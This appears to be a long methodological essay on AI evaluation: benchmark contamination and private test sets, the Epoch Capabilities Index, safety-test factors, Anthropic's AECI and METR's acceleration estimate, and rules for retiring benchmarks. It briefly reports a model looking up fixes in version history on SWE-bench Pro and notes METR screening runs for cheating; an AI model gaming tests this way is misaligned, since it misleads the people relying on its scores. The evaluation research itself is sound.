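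A gap between public and private scores is a sign of leakage only if the two sets are equally hard, and SWE-bench Pro's two sets may not be. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the private set, which uses start-ups' code. The 95% interval for this 4.9-point gap runs from about −0.5 to 10.3, so the gap could be due to chance. Other models had larger gaps, but Deng and colleagues attributed the lower private scores to the difficulty of commercial software and did not claim to have found leakage.

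A change in the gap is more informative than the gap itself. The difference in log-odds should stay about the same across model generations if the start-ups' code is simply harder, but grow if newer models have learned the public answers. The following table compares five models from Pro's launch with four later ones that Scale ran on both sets with the same newer software. The later models' private scores come from Morph.

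| Model | Public set | Start-ups' code | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 0.19 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 0.63 |
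| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 0.41 |

The average gap was 0.45 for the launch models and 0.41 for the later ones, so there is no sign of growing leakage. The sampling error on the change is about ±0.26, which could hide a small leak. New exposure to a fifth of the public answers would probably have shown up, since it would have widened the gap by about 0.4 for models at this level. The comparison cannot detect leaks that had already happened by September 2025, and the software changed between the two groups, which adds some doubt.

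The comparison also would not detect cheating that works on both sets. Opus 4.6, the model reported for looking up fixes in the version history, has the smallest gap in the table. If the start-ups' problems also came with their version history, looking up fixes would have raised both of its scores.

Mismatched conditions can also create a gap where there is no leak. Morph's own table compares Sonnet 4's private score of 9.1% with a public score of 42.7% from a run with the higher limits. The difference of 2.0 log-odds units might suggest massive contamination, but it falls to 0.76 with the capped public score of 17.6%.

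Assigning problems to the public and private parts at random would avoid unequal difficulty. But in software tests, if both parts use the same projects, a model trained on the public problems also learns the code behind the private ones, so its private score rises too and hides the leak. Using separate projects makes the private part safer, but the projects may differ in difficulty. On some of Pro's public projects every model solved fewer than 10% of the problems, while on others some models solved over half. This problem is worst in small collections. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) introduced a test in which agents build whole web applications, with eight applications released and nine held back. With so few, a single unusually hard application could produce a sizeable gap between the public and private scores.

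### How testing uses up secrecy

A private item is no longer fully private once an evaluator has used it to test a closed model, because the evaluator normally has to send it to the developer's servers. The developer receives the instructions, every file the agent reads and every solution it tries. The evaluator can withhold the grading tests and the reference answer, but a capable model or a hired engineer could work out an answer from the rest. The item can also end up in training data without any bad intent, if the company stores the session and later selects it for training.

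Evaluators can ask developers not to keep the data, but they usually have no way to check. Deng and colleagues tried to limit exposure by using only the public problems for their detailed analysis, in which GPT-5 classified failures. But they still had to run the start-ups' problems on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to get the first private scores. Models with downloadable weights are safer to test, because evaluators can run them on their own machines.

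The risk accumulates with use. Morph lists 14 models with scores on the start-ups' code. If each evaluation had carried an independent 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one would now be

1 − 0.98¹⁴ = 25%

The 2% is invented, and leaks are unlikely to be independent when several models come from one company. But if each evaluation carries any risk of a leak, the cumulative risk grows with every evaluation. A leaked item also cannot become secret again, and later models may all be trained on it.

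A private test set can become unreliable even if no item leaks, because developers can use its scores to choose which model to release. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a test of 276 items and releases the one that scores highest. If the true success rate is 50%, chance moves each score by about 3 points, and the published score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or by retesting the released version on items the evaluator has never used.

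Fresh items are therefore worth saving. Scale could divide its 858 held-out problems into six batches of 143 and use one at each major comparison. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error would rise from 1.7 points with the whole set to 4.2 points with one batch, but five batches would remain unused after the first comparison.

Another defence is to write new items. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's 113 tasks as written from scratch and never merged into the public projects, so a model cannot find the answers in those projects' histories. OpenAI also recommends writing tests privately and cites its GDPval test, for which professionals wrote the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work. It acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. For items that evaluators publish, it suggests password protection and canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers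 find a test in their training data and remove it. Both measures depend on the developer's cooperation.

### Dangerous items and outside checks

Evaluators have a second reason to keep biological and hacking tests secret. A set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, with expert answers, could help someone do it. A realistic hacking exercise may describe a weakness that still exists in working systems. This danger remains after the test becomes too easy for AI models. Evaluators may therefore never be able to release the items, whereas a retired coding test can be made public, as Pro's first version has been. A model trained on leaked hazard items may also have gained some of the dangerous knowledge, in which case its higher score partly reflects real capability.

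Keeping problems private prevents outsiders from checking the series. A blogger, a rival company, a safety organisation and a developer all found faults in Pro's public set because they could read the problems and run the tests. Scale built the private parts with much the same procedure. If the same share of their problems is faulty, that is about 340 of 1,134, and nobody without access can identify any of them. Three engineers reviewed each problem in Verified, and at least 82 faulty ones still remained, so even carefully prepared problems need later scrutiny.

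Evaluators can allow some outside checking without releasing the items publicly. They could publish whether each model passed or failed each numbered item, so that others could recalculate scores, look for items that had suddenly become easier and test the effect of dropping them. They could also give a few independent auditors access under a confidentiality agreement. However, publication exposed badly worded instructions to more readers than either measure would have, and each additional auditor is another possible source of a leak.

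## Joining tests after the fact: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Evaluators who retire a test without an overlap run may still find overlaps in published results. Developers report each new model's scores on several tests, and independent groups run the same tests on many models, so shared models link most of the popular tests, directly or through other tests. Ho and colleagues' method uses these unplanned overlaps to place every model and test on one scale. Epoch AI uses the method for its continuously updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI notes that tests tend to saturate within one to three years, so a longer trend has to combine several tests.

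### From scores to a common scale

The method predicts each score with the same S-shaped curve as in the link between two suites:

score = 1 / ( 1 + e^( −s × (C − D) ) )

As before, C is the model's ability, D the test's difficulty and s the slope. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each model has the same C on every test, and each test has the same D and s for every model. The software starts with every C and D at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and published scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values.

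This is close to item response theory, which NAEP used to put its pupils on a single scale, but with whole tests in place of single questions. Ho and colleagues chose average scores on whole tests because developers often publish nothing more detailed.

The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense questions, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public ECI uses larger numbers. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130, with no interval, presumably because that model helps to fix the scale.

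In an invented example of a chain, four models have taken three tests, but no model has taken both test A and test C.

| Model | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | — | — |
| P | 88% | 50% | — |
| Q | — | 88% | 27% |
| R | — | — | 73% |

Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that test A has difficulty 0. Model O scores 50% on A, so its ability is 0. Model P scores 88% on A, which is 2 in log-odds, so its ability is 2. P scores 50% on test B, so B's difficulty is also 2. Model Q's ability is 2 units above B's difficulty, at 4. Q scores 27% on test C, which is −1 in log-odds, so C's difficulty is 5. Model R's ability is 1 unit above C's difficulty, at 6. R is therefore 6 units above O, although they have no test in common, and R should score 99.8% on test A.

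An error anywhere in the chain affects every estimate beyond it. If P had seen some of test B's answers and scored 60% instead of 50%, B would look 0.41 units easier than it is, and the estimates for Q, C and R would all be 0.41 too low. The example treats the slopes as known, but when they are unknown, each link needs at least two shared models of different ability. Real data have many overlapping scores that are inconsistent with one another, so the fitted estimates are a compromise among them.

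### The trend since 2023

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, covering about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, under consistent conditions, and others from outside sources whose conditions varied. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer tests.

Among models that were the best at their release, ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The growth looked roughly linear, and the method did not assume this trend, since it does not use release dates.

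Growth sped up partway through the trend, though. When Ho and colleagues allowed one break in the line, it fell in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after, a ratio of 1.95. A forecaster waiting for a further 1.65 units would expect three years at the average rate but 2.4 at the later one. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the average to 0.42. Epoch AI has since reported a similar break on the ECI, a 90% acceleration in the same month. In a separate check, it found an acceleration on three of four measures, all but a machine learning test called WeirdML V2, but added that few tests cover a wide enough range of models for such an analysis.

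The fitted curves reproduce published scores fairly well. They explain 81% of the variation on average for tests with more than 40 scores, and 71% for tests with more than 25. The models' estimated abilities also predict METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted this relation on about 60% of the models METR had measured, and it explained 85% of the variation among the rest. Scores on single tests explained a median of 62%.

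The choice of tests matters more. Ho and colleagues dropped tests at random 100 times and refitted the model. The growth rate usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64, which suggests the trend is real. But that range is about as wide as the interval around the main estimate, so the choice of tests can add as much uncertainty to the rate as the scatter of the models does.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration, using simulated data in which growth doubled at a known date. With moderate noise, it did so within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. It would also have narrowly missed the acceleration of 2024, because they set the threshold for detection at a doubling of growth. They recommend using the method as an alarm to prompt further investigation.

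### Why old scores have to stay public

Without the scores on test B, nothing in the example would connect test A to test C, and the data would no longer determine how R compares with P. The software would still return estimates for both, because the penalty on extreme values would determine their relative positions. If the penalty pulls values towards zero, as such penalties usually do, R would be ranked below P, although R is 4 units stronger. An analyst should therefore check that the tests form a connected chain before relying on the estimates.

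Withdrawing a test's scores more often weakens the links between tests than breaks them. The rule that Ho and colleagues used excludes a model with four scores if it loses one, so its other three scores no longer help link the tests they came from.

Suppose nine models connect A to B and another nine connect B to C, and the difference between a model's scores on two linked tests varies by 0.3 log-odds units from model to model. Each link then has a standard error of 0.1, and the errors combine along the chain:

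√( 0.1² + 0.1² ) = 0.14

If each link has only one model, the combined error is 0.42. At the earlier examples' growth rate of one log-odds unit every six months, the error in a forecast date would rise from about 25 days to two and a half months.

Keeping legacy scores public therefore takes the least effort of the four practices, and any later repair depends on it. A usable record must include the score, the versions and the test conditions, but it can leave out the tasks. An evaluator with a secret hacking or biology suite could publish such a record for every model, which would let others join the suite to other tests without seeing any of its tasks.

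Results for each item are better still, because with the test averages that Ho and colleagues use, a subject's weight depends on how its questions are divided into tests. Splitting one test into two similar halves doubles its influence. Keeping both a retired coding test and its successor in the pool would have the same effect, so an analyst who does this may have to reduce their weight.

Hazard suites currently add little to the index. Of the 38 tests, only Cybench was built to measure a dangerous ability, and most models scored near the bottom of its range at the time. As in a planned overlap run, a suite is useful here only if models score near the middle of its range, so all-or-nothing results such as those from AISI's Zero Energy network would contribute little.

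### One ability or several

The method reduces each model to a single number. Models clearly have more than one skill, so the question is how much this distorts the links between tests.

The distortion seems modest for general capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on a reasoning test agreed with rankings on a knowledge test about as well as with rankings on another reasoning test. Summarization was the only capability label they examined that was distinct from the others. A single number therefore captures much of what these tests have in common.

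Part of each score still depends on the particular test rather than on general ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that a general ability plus a separate factor for each test fitted the answers better than a general ability alone. The average prediction error fell only slightly, from 0.23 to 0.21. But the separate factors can still bias a link between two tests if the models that took both have similar strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Linking those two tests through Claude models alone would make GeoBench look harder than it is for other models.

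The leaderboard's sample was large, but many of its entries were variants of a few underlying models, and Hardy and colleagues warn that counting them as independent makes results look too precise. A model's submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than its type of architecture did.

Differences in test conditions are another source of error. When a model had results under several settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest score. That is sensible for measuring what the model can do, but evaluators tend to give newer models better tools and larger budgets, so some of the growth in the index may come from the conditions. Test conditions can have a large effect on scores, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Pro.

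Developers also choose which results to publish, and reporting only a model's best results makes it look stronger. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated models' abilities separately using tests that leading developers had reported and tests that none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, equal to about two and a half months of growth. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine tests in one group and ten in the other, the check could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

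### Safety tests that share a label

Hazard evaluations measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and the case for combining results into a single number is much weaker for tendencies. Desai and colleagues found that safety tests with the same label often ranked models differently. Within the categories of refusal, bias and detection of unsafe content, correlations between tests were often close to zero or negative. Rankings on tests of ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more closely with capability tests than with one another.

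Desai and colleagues estimated that a shared scoring format had about twice the weight of a shared concept in explaining why two tests rank models alike. When they distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, a shared concept no longer helped explain the agreement. An evaluator who replaces a multiple-choice safety test with a model-graded one on the same subject may therefore get a different ranking even if the models' behaviour is unchanged. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove the tests are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several parts. They also left out tasks that take more than one exchange, so their results do not cover hacking agents or long research tasks.

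In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight safety tests and fitted the same kind of curve to each question, with its own difficulty and slope. A single factor explained 47% of the differences between models and fitted badly. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

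| Test | What it is meant to test | Grader | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
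| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Automatic text comparison | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

The five tests of refusing harmful requests are spread over all three factors. If an evaluator replaced AdvBench with HarmBench because both measure refusal, the new series would measure something partly different. The factors also differ in how their tests are graded. A language model grades all four tests in the refusal group, while the two in the contextual-harm group are the only tests graded by matching set phrases. Grading may therefore explain some of the separation between the factors, which would fit the findings of Desai and colleagues.

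Averaging the tests would hide real changes. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. If a model simply began to refuse more requests, its scores would rise on the first two tests and fall on the third, and its average could stay the same.

Because item response theory does not require every model to answer the same questions, an evaluator can keep an old series going with part of a retired test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, chosen to suit each model, were enough to recover the full score on several of the tests. But choosing questions this way requires more models than most hazard suites have. The researchers split the models into halves and picked the 25 questions that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent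 power to separate models on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A statistical correction for small samples raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

A general index is therefore a reasonable rough guide to dangerous abilities that grow with overall skill, but a poor guide to tendencies. Even for abilities, it can mislead about a particular hazard. Removing virology from a model's training data might barely change its place on the index while greatly reducing how much it could help an attacker. Evaluators can look for such gaps by comparing a model's hazard score with the score its general ability predicts, but only if they keep running the hazard test.

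### Anthropic's index and METR's estimate

Anthropic has published its own version of the index, the AECI, in system cards since the Claude Mythos Preview card in April 2026. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that card, the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so the AECI's values are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

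Anthropic uses the AECI to assess whether AI is speeding up AI development. It fits one line to the scores of its best models before a chosen date and another to the scores of those after, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR, with access to internal data, did a similar calculation in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

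Much depends on this ratio. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

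Besides using the index, METR interviewed staff and examined data on computing power and training. Overall, it judged that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a true speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the statistical interval around the 1.9 estimate.

The ratio depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7. METR's figure was higher, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed this to including models not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, whose training finished between July and October. Although there are only three, they sit at the end of the later line, where a point has the most influence on the slope.

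### How a change of tests could move the 1.9

The choice of WinoGrande or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reference point does not affect the ratio of 1.9 between the two slopes. Adding a constant to every value changes neither slope, and stretching the whole scale changes both in proportion. An error does affect the ratio if it is larger on one side of October 2025 than on the other. A change of tests can produce such an error, because the newest models need the newest tests.

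*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that the later line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have risen by about 15. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, as Ho and colleagues suspected of their own, models that do well on those tests look too strong. If scores are correct at the start of a year but 3 points too high at the end, true growth was 26 points, and the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.7. An error of 5 points would lower the ratio to 1.6.

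An error in the slopes of the new tests would have a different effect. The method converts a gap in log-odds into a gap in ability by dividing by the slope:

gap in ability = gap in log-odds / s

If the estimated slopes are 20% too low, gaps between models estimated from those tests will be 25% too large, and a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as 1.9. Both kinds of error are hard to detect while only a few strong models have taken the new tests. As later models take them, the estimates will improve, and the values for models already on the chart may change.

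Faulty tests could bias the ratio the other way, because wrong answer keys lower the strongest models' scores and so the fit places those models too low. The true acceleration would then be larger than 1.9. An interval calculated from the models' scatter around their two lines would not cover any of these errors, because each error shifts many of the later models in the same direction.

Anthropic has already changed the tests behind the index. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the company based Opus 4.8's value on 11 tests, down from 25 at earlier launches, and that all the values on the new chart had shifted slightly. If test-specific differences are independent and equally large, cutting the number of tests from 25 to 11 increases the error they cause by about half. Combining values from the old and new charts would also add a small false change to the trend.

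The mix of subjects in an index also matters. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. METR lists the focus on checkable tasks as one reason its estimate could be too high. It adds that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

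The break does not seem to come from Anthropic's internal tests alone. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist replied to METR that Anthropic's models also speed up in late 2025 on the public ECI. This is good evidence that something changed, although the two indices may share weaknesses, such as relying on tasks that are easy to check. nostalgebraist disputes the cause, arguing that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic may have made the same gain a year later. Anthropic's earlier rate would then be a poor baseline. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate were 20% higher, the ratio would be 1.6.

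Analysts also have to decide what shape of change to look for. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic calculated the ratio with the break at several models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the data well. A jump and a faster trend lead to different forecasts because a jump happens only once.

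Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because the scores behind the index are not public. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off a chart. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would help others go faster.

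Anthropic could publish a table of scores, which would reveal far less than an account of its training methods. The table could number the tests instead of naming them and state when each one entered the index. Others could then refit the index using only the tests that both earlier and later models had taken. If the ratio stayed near 1.9, the newer tests could not be responsible for it. If it fell, readers would still have to work out whether the new tests had exaggerated the growth or the old ones had become too easy to measure it.

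## Proposed rules for retiring tests, and what they cost

Analysts can link tests later only if somebody ran suitable models on them and kept the scores. Written rules could make this happen more reliably. San Joaquin and colleagues offer the fullest proposal, which describes how an organisation should decide to retire a benchmark, announce the decision and preserve the old material.

### A procedure for retirement

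Their paper lists seven grounds for retiring a test, including saturation, contamination and faulty answer keys. A test can also be unbalanced, so that a model scores well by always giving the most common answer. Its task may be obsolete, as unscrambling words may be for models built to reason. It may rest on an outdated assumption. For example, one popular long-document test has a model find a single hidden fact, while real users often need it to find several and reason about them. Finally, the meaning of a task or its labels can shift as language and customs change.

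San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical limits and want judgments to build up like case law, so evaluators could still disagree about when a test is finished.

Retirement can be full or partial. In a partial retirement, the organisation keeps the sound items and repairs or removes the rest, which suits a test where some questions have leaked or are mislabelled. Full retirement suits a test whose whole task or design is out of date. The items that survive a partial retirement can serve as anchor items to link old and new scores in a trend, while a full retirement leaves only overlap models for this.

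The procedure has three phases:

- **Assessment:** the test's developers, or an outside body such as a government agency, regularly check scores and published criticism. Developers can appeal against an outside body's decision.
- **Reporting:** the organisation publishes its reasons, a timetable, any replacement and guidance on how to read past results. It also explains how researchers can get permission to keep using the old test.
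- **Notification:** the organisation marks the test as retired, much as journals mark retracted articles, and contacts its main users.

San Joaquin and colleagues also want each version of a test to have its own permanent identifier, included in every citation of the test. They ask developers to plan from the start how to archive the data and code. These rules would reduce confusion like that over SWE-bench Pro, a name that now covers two sets of problems.

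The procedure does not require an overlap run or a set of anchor items. The paper's two sample notices, which combine real flaws with invented decisions, show how much this omission matters. The first retires the flawed parts of the original SWE-bench, declares past results no longer valid for comparison and directs users to SWE-bench Verified. The second retires flawed tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, and tells users to drop those tasks from past results and reassess the models on the rest.

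Only the second notice lets the series continue, but the same repair was possible for the first test. All 500 problems in Verified came from the original SWE-bench, so anyone who had kept each model's result on each problem could have recalculated the old scores on those 500.

One notice takes effect six months after its announcement, and the other after three. Either period would be long enough to run several models on both tests, and one added sentence could require these runs.

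One recommendation might even make linking harder. San Joaquin and colleagues want regulators and industry bodies to discourage developers from using retired tests. This makes sense for a contaminated test that overstates new models' abilities. But if the test is merely saturated, an evaluator may still want to run a new model on it to complete an overlap. The exception for authorised research would have to cover such runs.

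The paper suggests that the EU's AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, keep lists of retired tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers selling in the EU would then have to update their model reports by a set deadline. The office could also ask for an overlap run before listing a test, but it would need enough staff to keep up. In a July 2025 statement, the chairs appointed by the European Commission to draft the EU's safety code warned that the office seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends at the frontier. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also suggested reviewing the code about every two years, but METR's January 2026 suite became unreliable for the strongest model in just over three months.

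### What developers should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. Several of these criteria would help anyone trying to continue a series of test results.

| What the report should state | How it helps a series |
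|---|---|
| Number of items, and how the developer chose any subset | Shows whether two scores cover the same items |
| Departures from the test designer's method | Reveals a change in answer format or scoring |
| Exact model version | Keeps updated versions of a model apart |
| The model used as a grader, and any changes to it | Reveals a change of grader |
| Prompts, tools, and limits on time and tokens | Lets later evaluators repeat the conditions |
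| Number of runs and statistical uncertainty | Allows a linking error to be calculated |
| Results under other test conditions | Helps separate ability from the setup |

Reviewers apply STREAM to one document at a time and do not count information published elsewhere. No criterion covers scores on an earlier suite or the link between that suite and a new one, so a developer could earn full marks for a test that no earlier model had taken.

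The standard's closest equivalent to an overlap run is its rule on model versions. To get full marks, a developer that tested only an earlier version of the model it released must estimate how far the two versions differ in capability. McCaslin and colleagues suggest running both on an unsaturated benchmark. A similar rule could have developers run the same model on the old and new test suites when they change tests.

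STREAM also calls for forecasts. For full marks, developers must explain how performance might improve over the next three to six months and estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. A developer that has just changed suites could base such a forecast on its past scores only if it had a link between the old suite and the new one.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared the standard with the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in its count, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. Missing items included example questions, full details of how the developers drew out the models' abilities, and the results that would have changed the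 developers' conclusions.

The second omission does the most harm to a series, because nobody can repeat a test under conditions that the developer has not described. An evaluator who uses such reports to link two suites cannot tell whether a lower score came from a harder test or a less generous setup.

A test's format can hide progress, as the comparison's scores on the Virology Capabilities Test show. OpenAI had its models pick one correct answer per question, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. When SecureBio, which helped create the test, required models to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. That is a gain of 0.38 log-odds units, or a little over two months of progress at the growth rate used earlier. The o3 and Gemini reports also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so a shared name is a poor reason to join their scores to later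 ones.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison measures reporting practice at the time, not compliance with the standard. Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, but they invited the companies to challenge their assessments. They also thought that reports had become more detailed over time.

### The EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who sign it to record a version number, the date, what changed and why each time they update their safety framework for severe risks. A test series needs the same kind of record. But the rule applies to the framework, which may describe tests only at a high level, so a developer could replace a test suite without changing the framework.

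The code also calls for lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, for example after a certain amount of training. If a developer used the same suite each time, it would collect many more comparable scores than by testing only finished models. However, developers don't have to repeat parts of an earlier risk assessment that are still appropriate, which saves money but gives them less reason to rerun old tests.

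The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says developers must draw out a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art methods and match the resources that misusers might have. Because those methods keep improving, a developer that follows this rule will test each new model with better methods than the last, which makes the results less comparable and inflates the trend. The developer could avoid this by testing each model under fixed conditions for the trend and again with the best available methods for the risk decision, though this would require extra runs.

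Another rule, on outside evaluation, could encourage overlap runs. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that developers must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki says that comparable benchmark performance is part of the case for the first exemption. If the suite has changed since the earlier model was assessed, the developer needs to link scores from the two versions or rerun the earlier model on the new one.

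Signing the code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. METR and AISI produce some of the most closely watched series, but they do not develop such models, so the code does not apply to them. Developers who sign must keep documentation on each model for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but outside analysts can use those records only if the developers share them.

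### What an overlap run costs

To measure one model's time horizon, METR says its staff first set up access and try the model on a small set of tasks, adjusting the supporting software until failures reflect the model and not the setup. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but often the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, METR uses automatic checks and several human reviewers to look for runs in which the model cheated.

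The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Five overlap models would therefore need about 5,000 runs and five to ten weeks if METR tested them one after another. At the growth rate METR reported in November 2026, the leading time horizon would increase by 25% to 55% in that time. These figures are probably too high for models that METR has tested before, since it already knows how to run them. It could also test several models at once if it had enough staff. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 people and gets free computing credits from the major AI companies, so staff time is probably scarcer than computing.

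Other evaluators have to pay for the runs, and prices vary widely. Scale capped its first tests on SWE-bench Pro at $2 per problem, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168. At those prices, 5,000 runs would cost $10,000 or $840,000. METR's tasks range from seconds to weeks of human work, so the average cost per run would probably fall between $2 and $168. Open-ended research tasks can cost far more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 on a single task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model.

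A useful overlap run can still be cheap. Running Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's new network would link that network to the earlier ones, and twelve attempts at the two Astra models' median costs would total between $2,000 and $5,100. Failed attempts might cost more if the model kept working until it reached a limit, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of the five months AISI spent building the network.

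Human testers are more expensive, at $200 to $350 an hour according to a METR researcher. At those rates, timing four people on a single 200-hour task would cost $160,000 to $280,000. Timing four people on each of the 26 long tasks in the January suite that lack measured times would take at least 832 hours and cost at least $166,000 to $291,000. METR's link depends on human times, so keeping old tasks that people have already timed saves money as well as preserving the trend.

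Precision depends on the number of overlap models. Suppose the difference between a model's scores on two suites varies by 0.3 log-odds units from model to model, and ability grows by one unit every six months.

| Overlap models | Runs | 95% margin on the link | Effect on a forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | ±0.75 | ±4.5 months |
| 5 | 5,000 | ±0.37 | ±2.2 months |
| 10 | 10,000 | ±0.21 | ±1.3 months |

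Going from three models to five halves the margin of error, partly because three models give a poor estimate of how much the difference varies. Adding another five costs more than twice as much as adding those two and reduces the margin by less than a month. Five is therefore a sensible target if the models span a wide range of ability and do not all come from one developer.

### Models that evaluators can no longer run

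San Joaquin and colleagues call replacing a benchmark quick and cheap compared with replacing a training dataset. They are right, since changing a training dataset may mean retraining a model. But each overlap model still takes a week or more of work, and evaluators can't run a model that its developer has withdrawn, whatever their budget.

Withdrawal dates can therefore matter more than money. With two months' notice from a developer, an evaluator who needs one to two weeks per model could test four to eight models, but only if the new tasks already exist. An evaluator who starts writing them when the notice arrives will probably be too late. METR could do its last-minute runs on two OpenAI models only because the new tasks were ready.

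Models with downloadable weights remain available, but evaluators may not be able to run them safely on private tasks. METR usually relies on a hosting company, which must run the model correctly and retain no data. If no company does both, the evaluator has to run the model on its own machines or leave out the private tasks, which would weaken the link.

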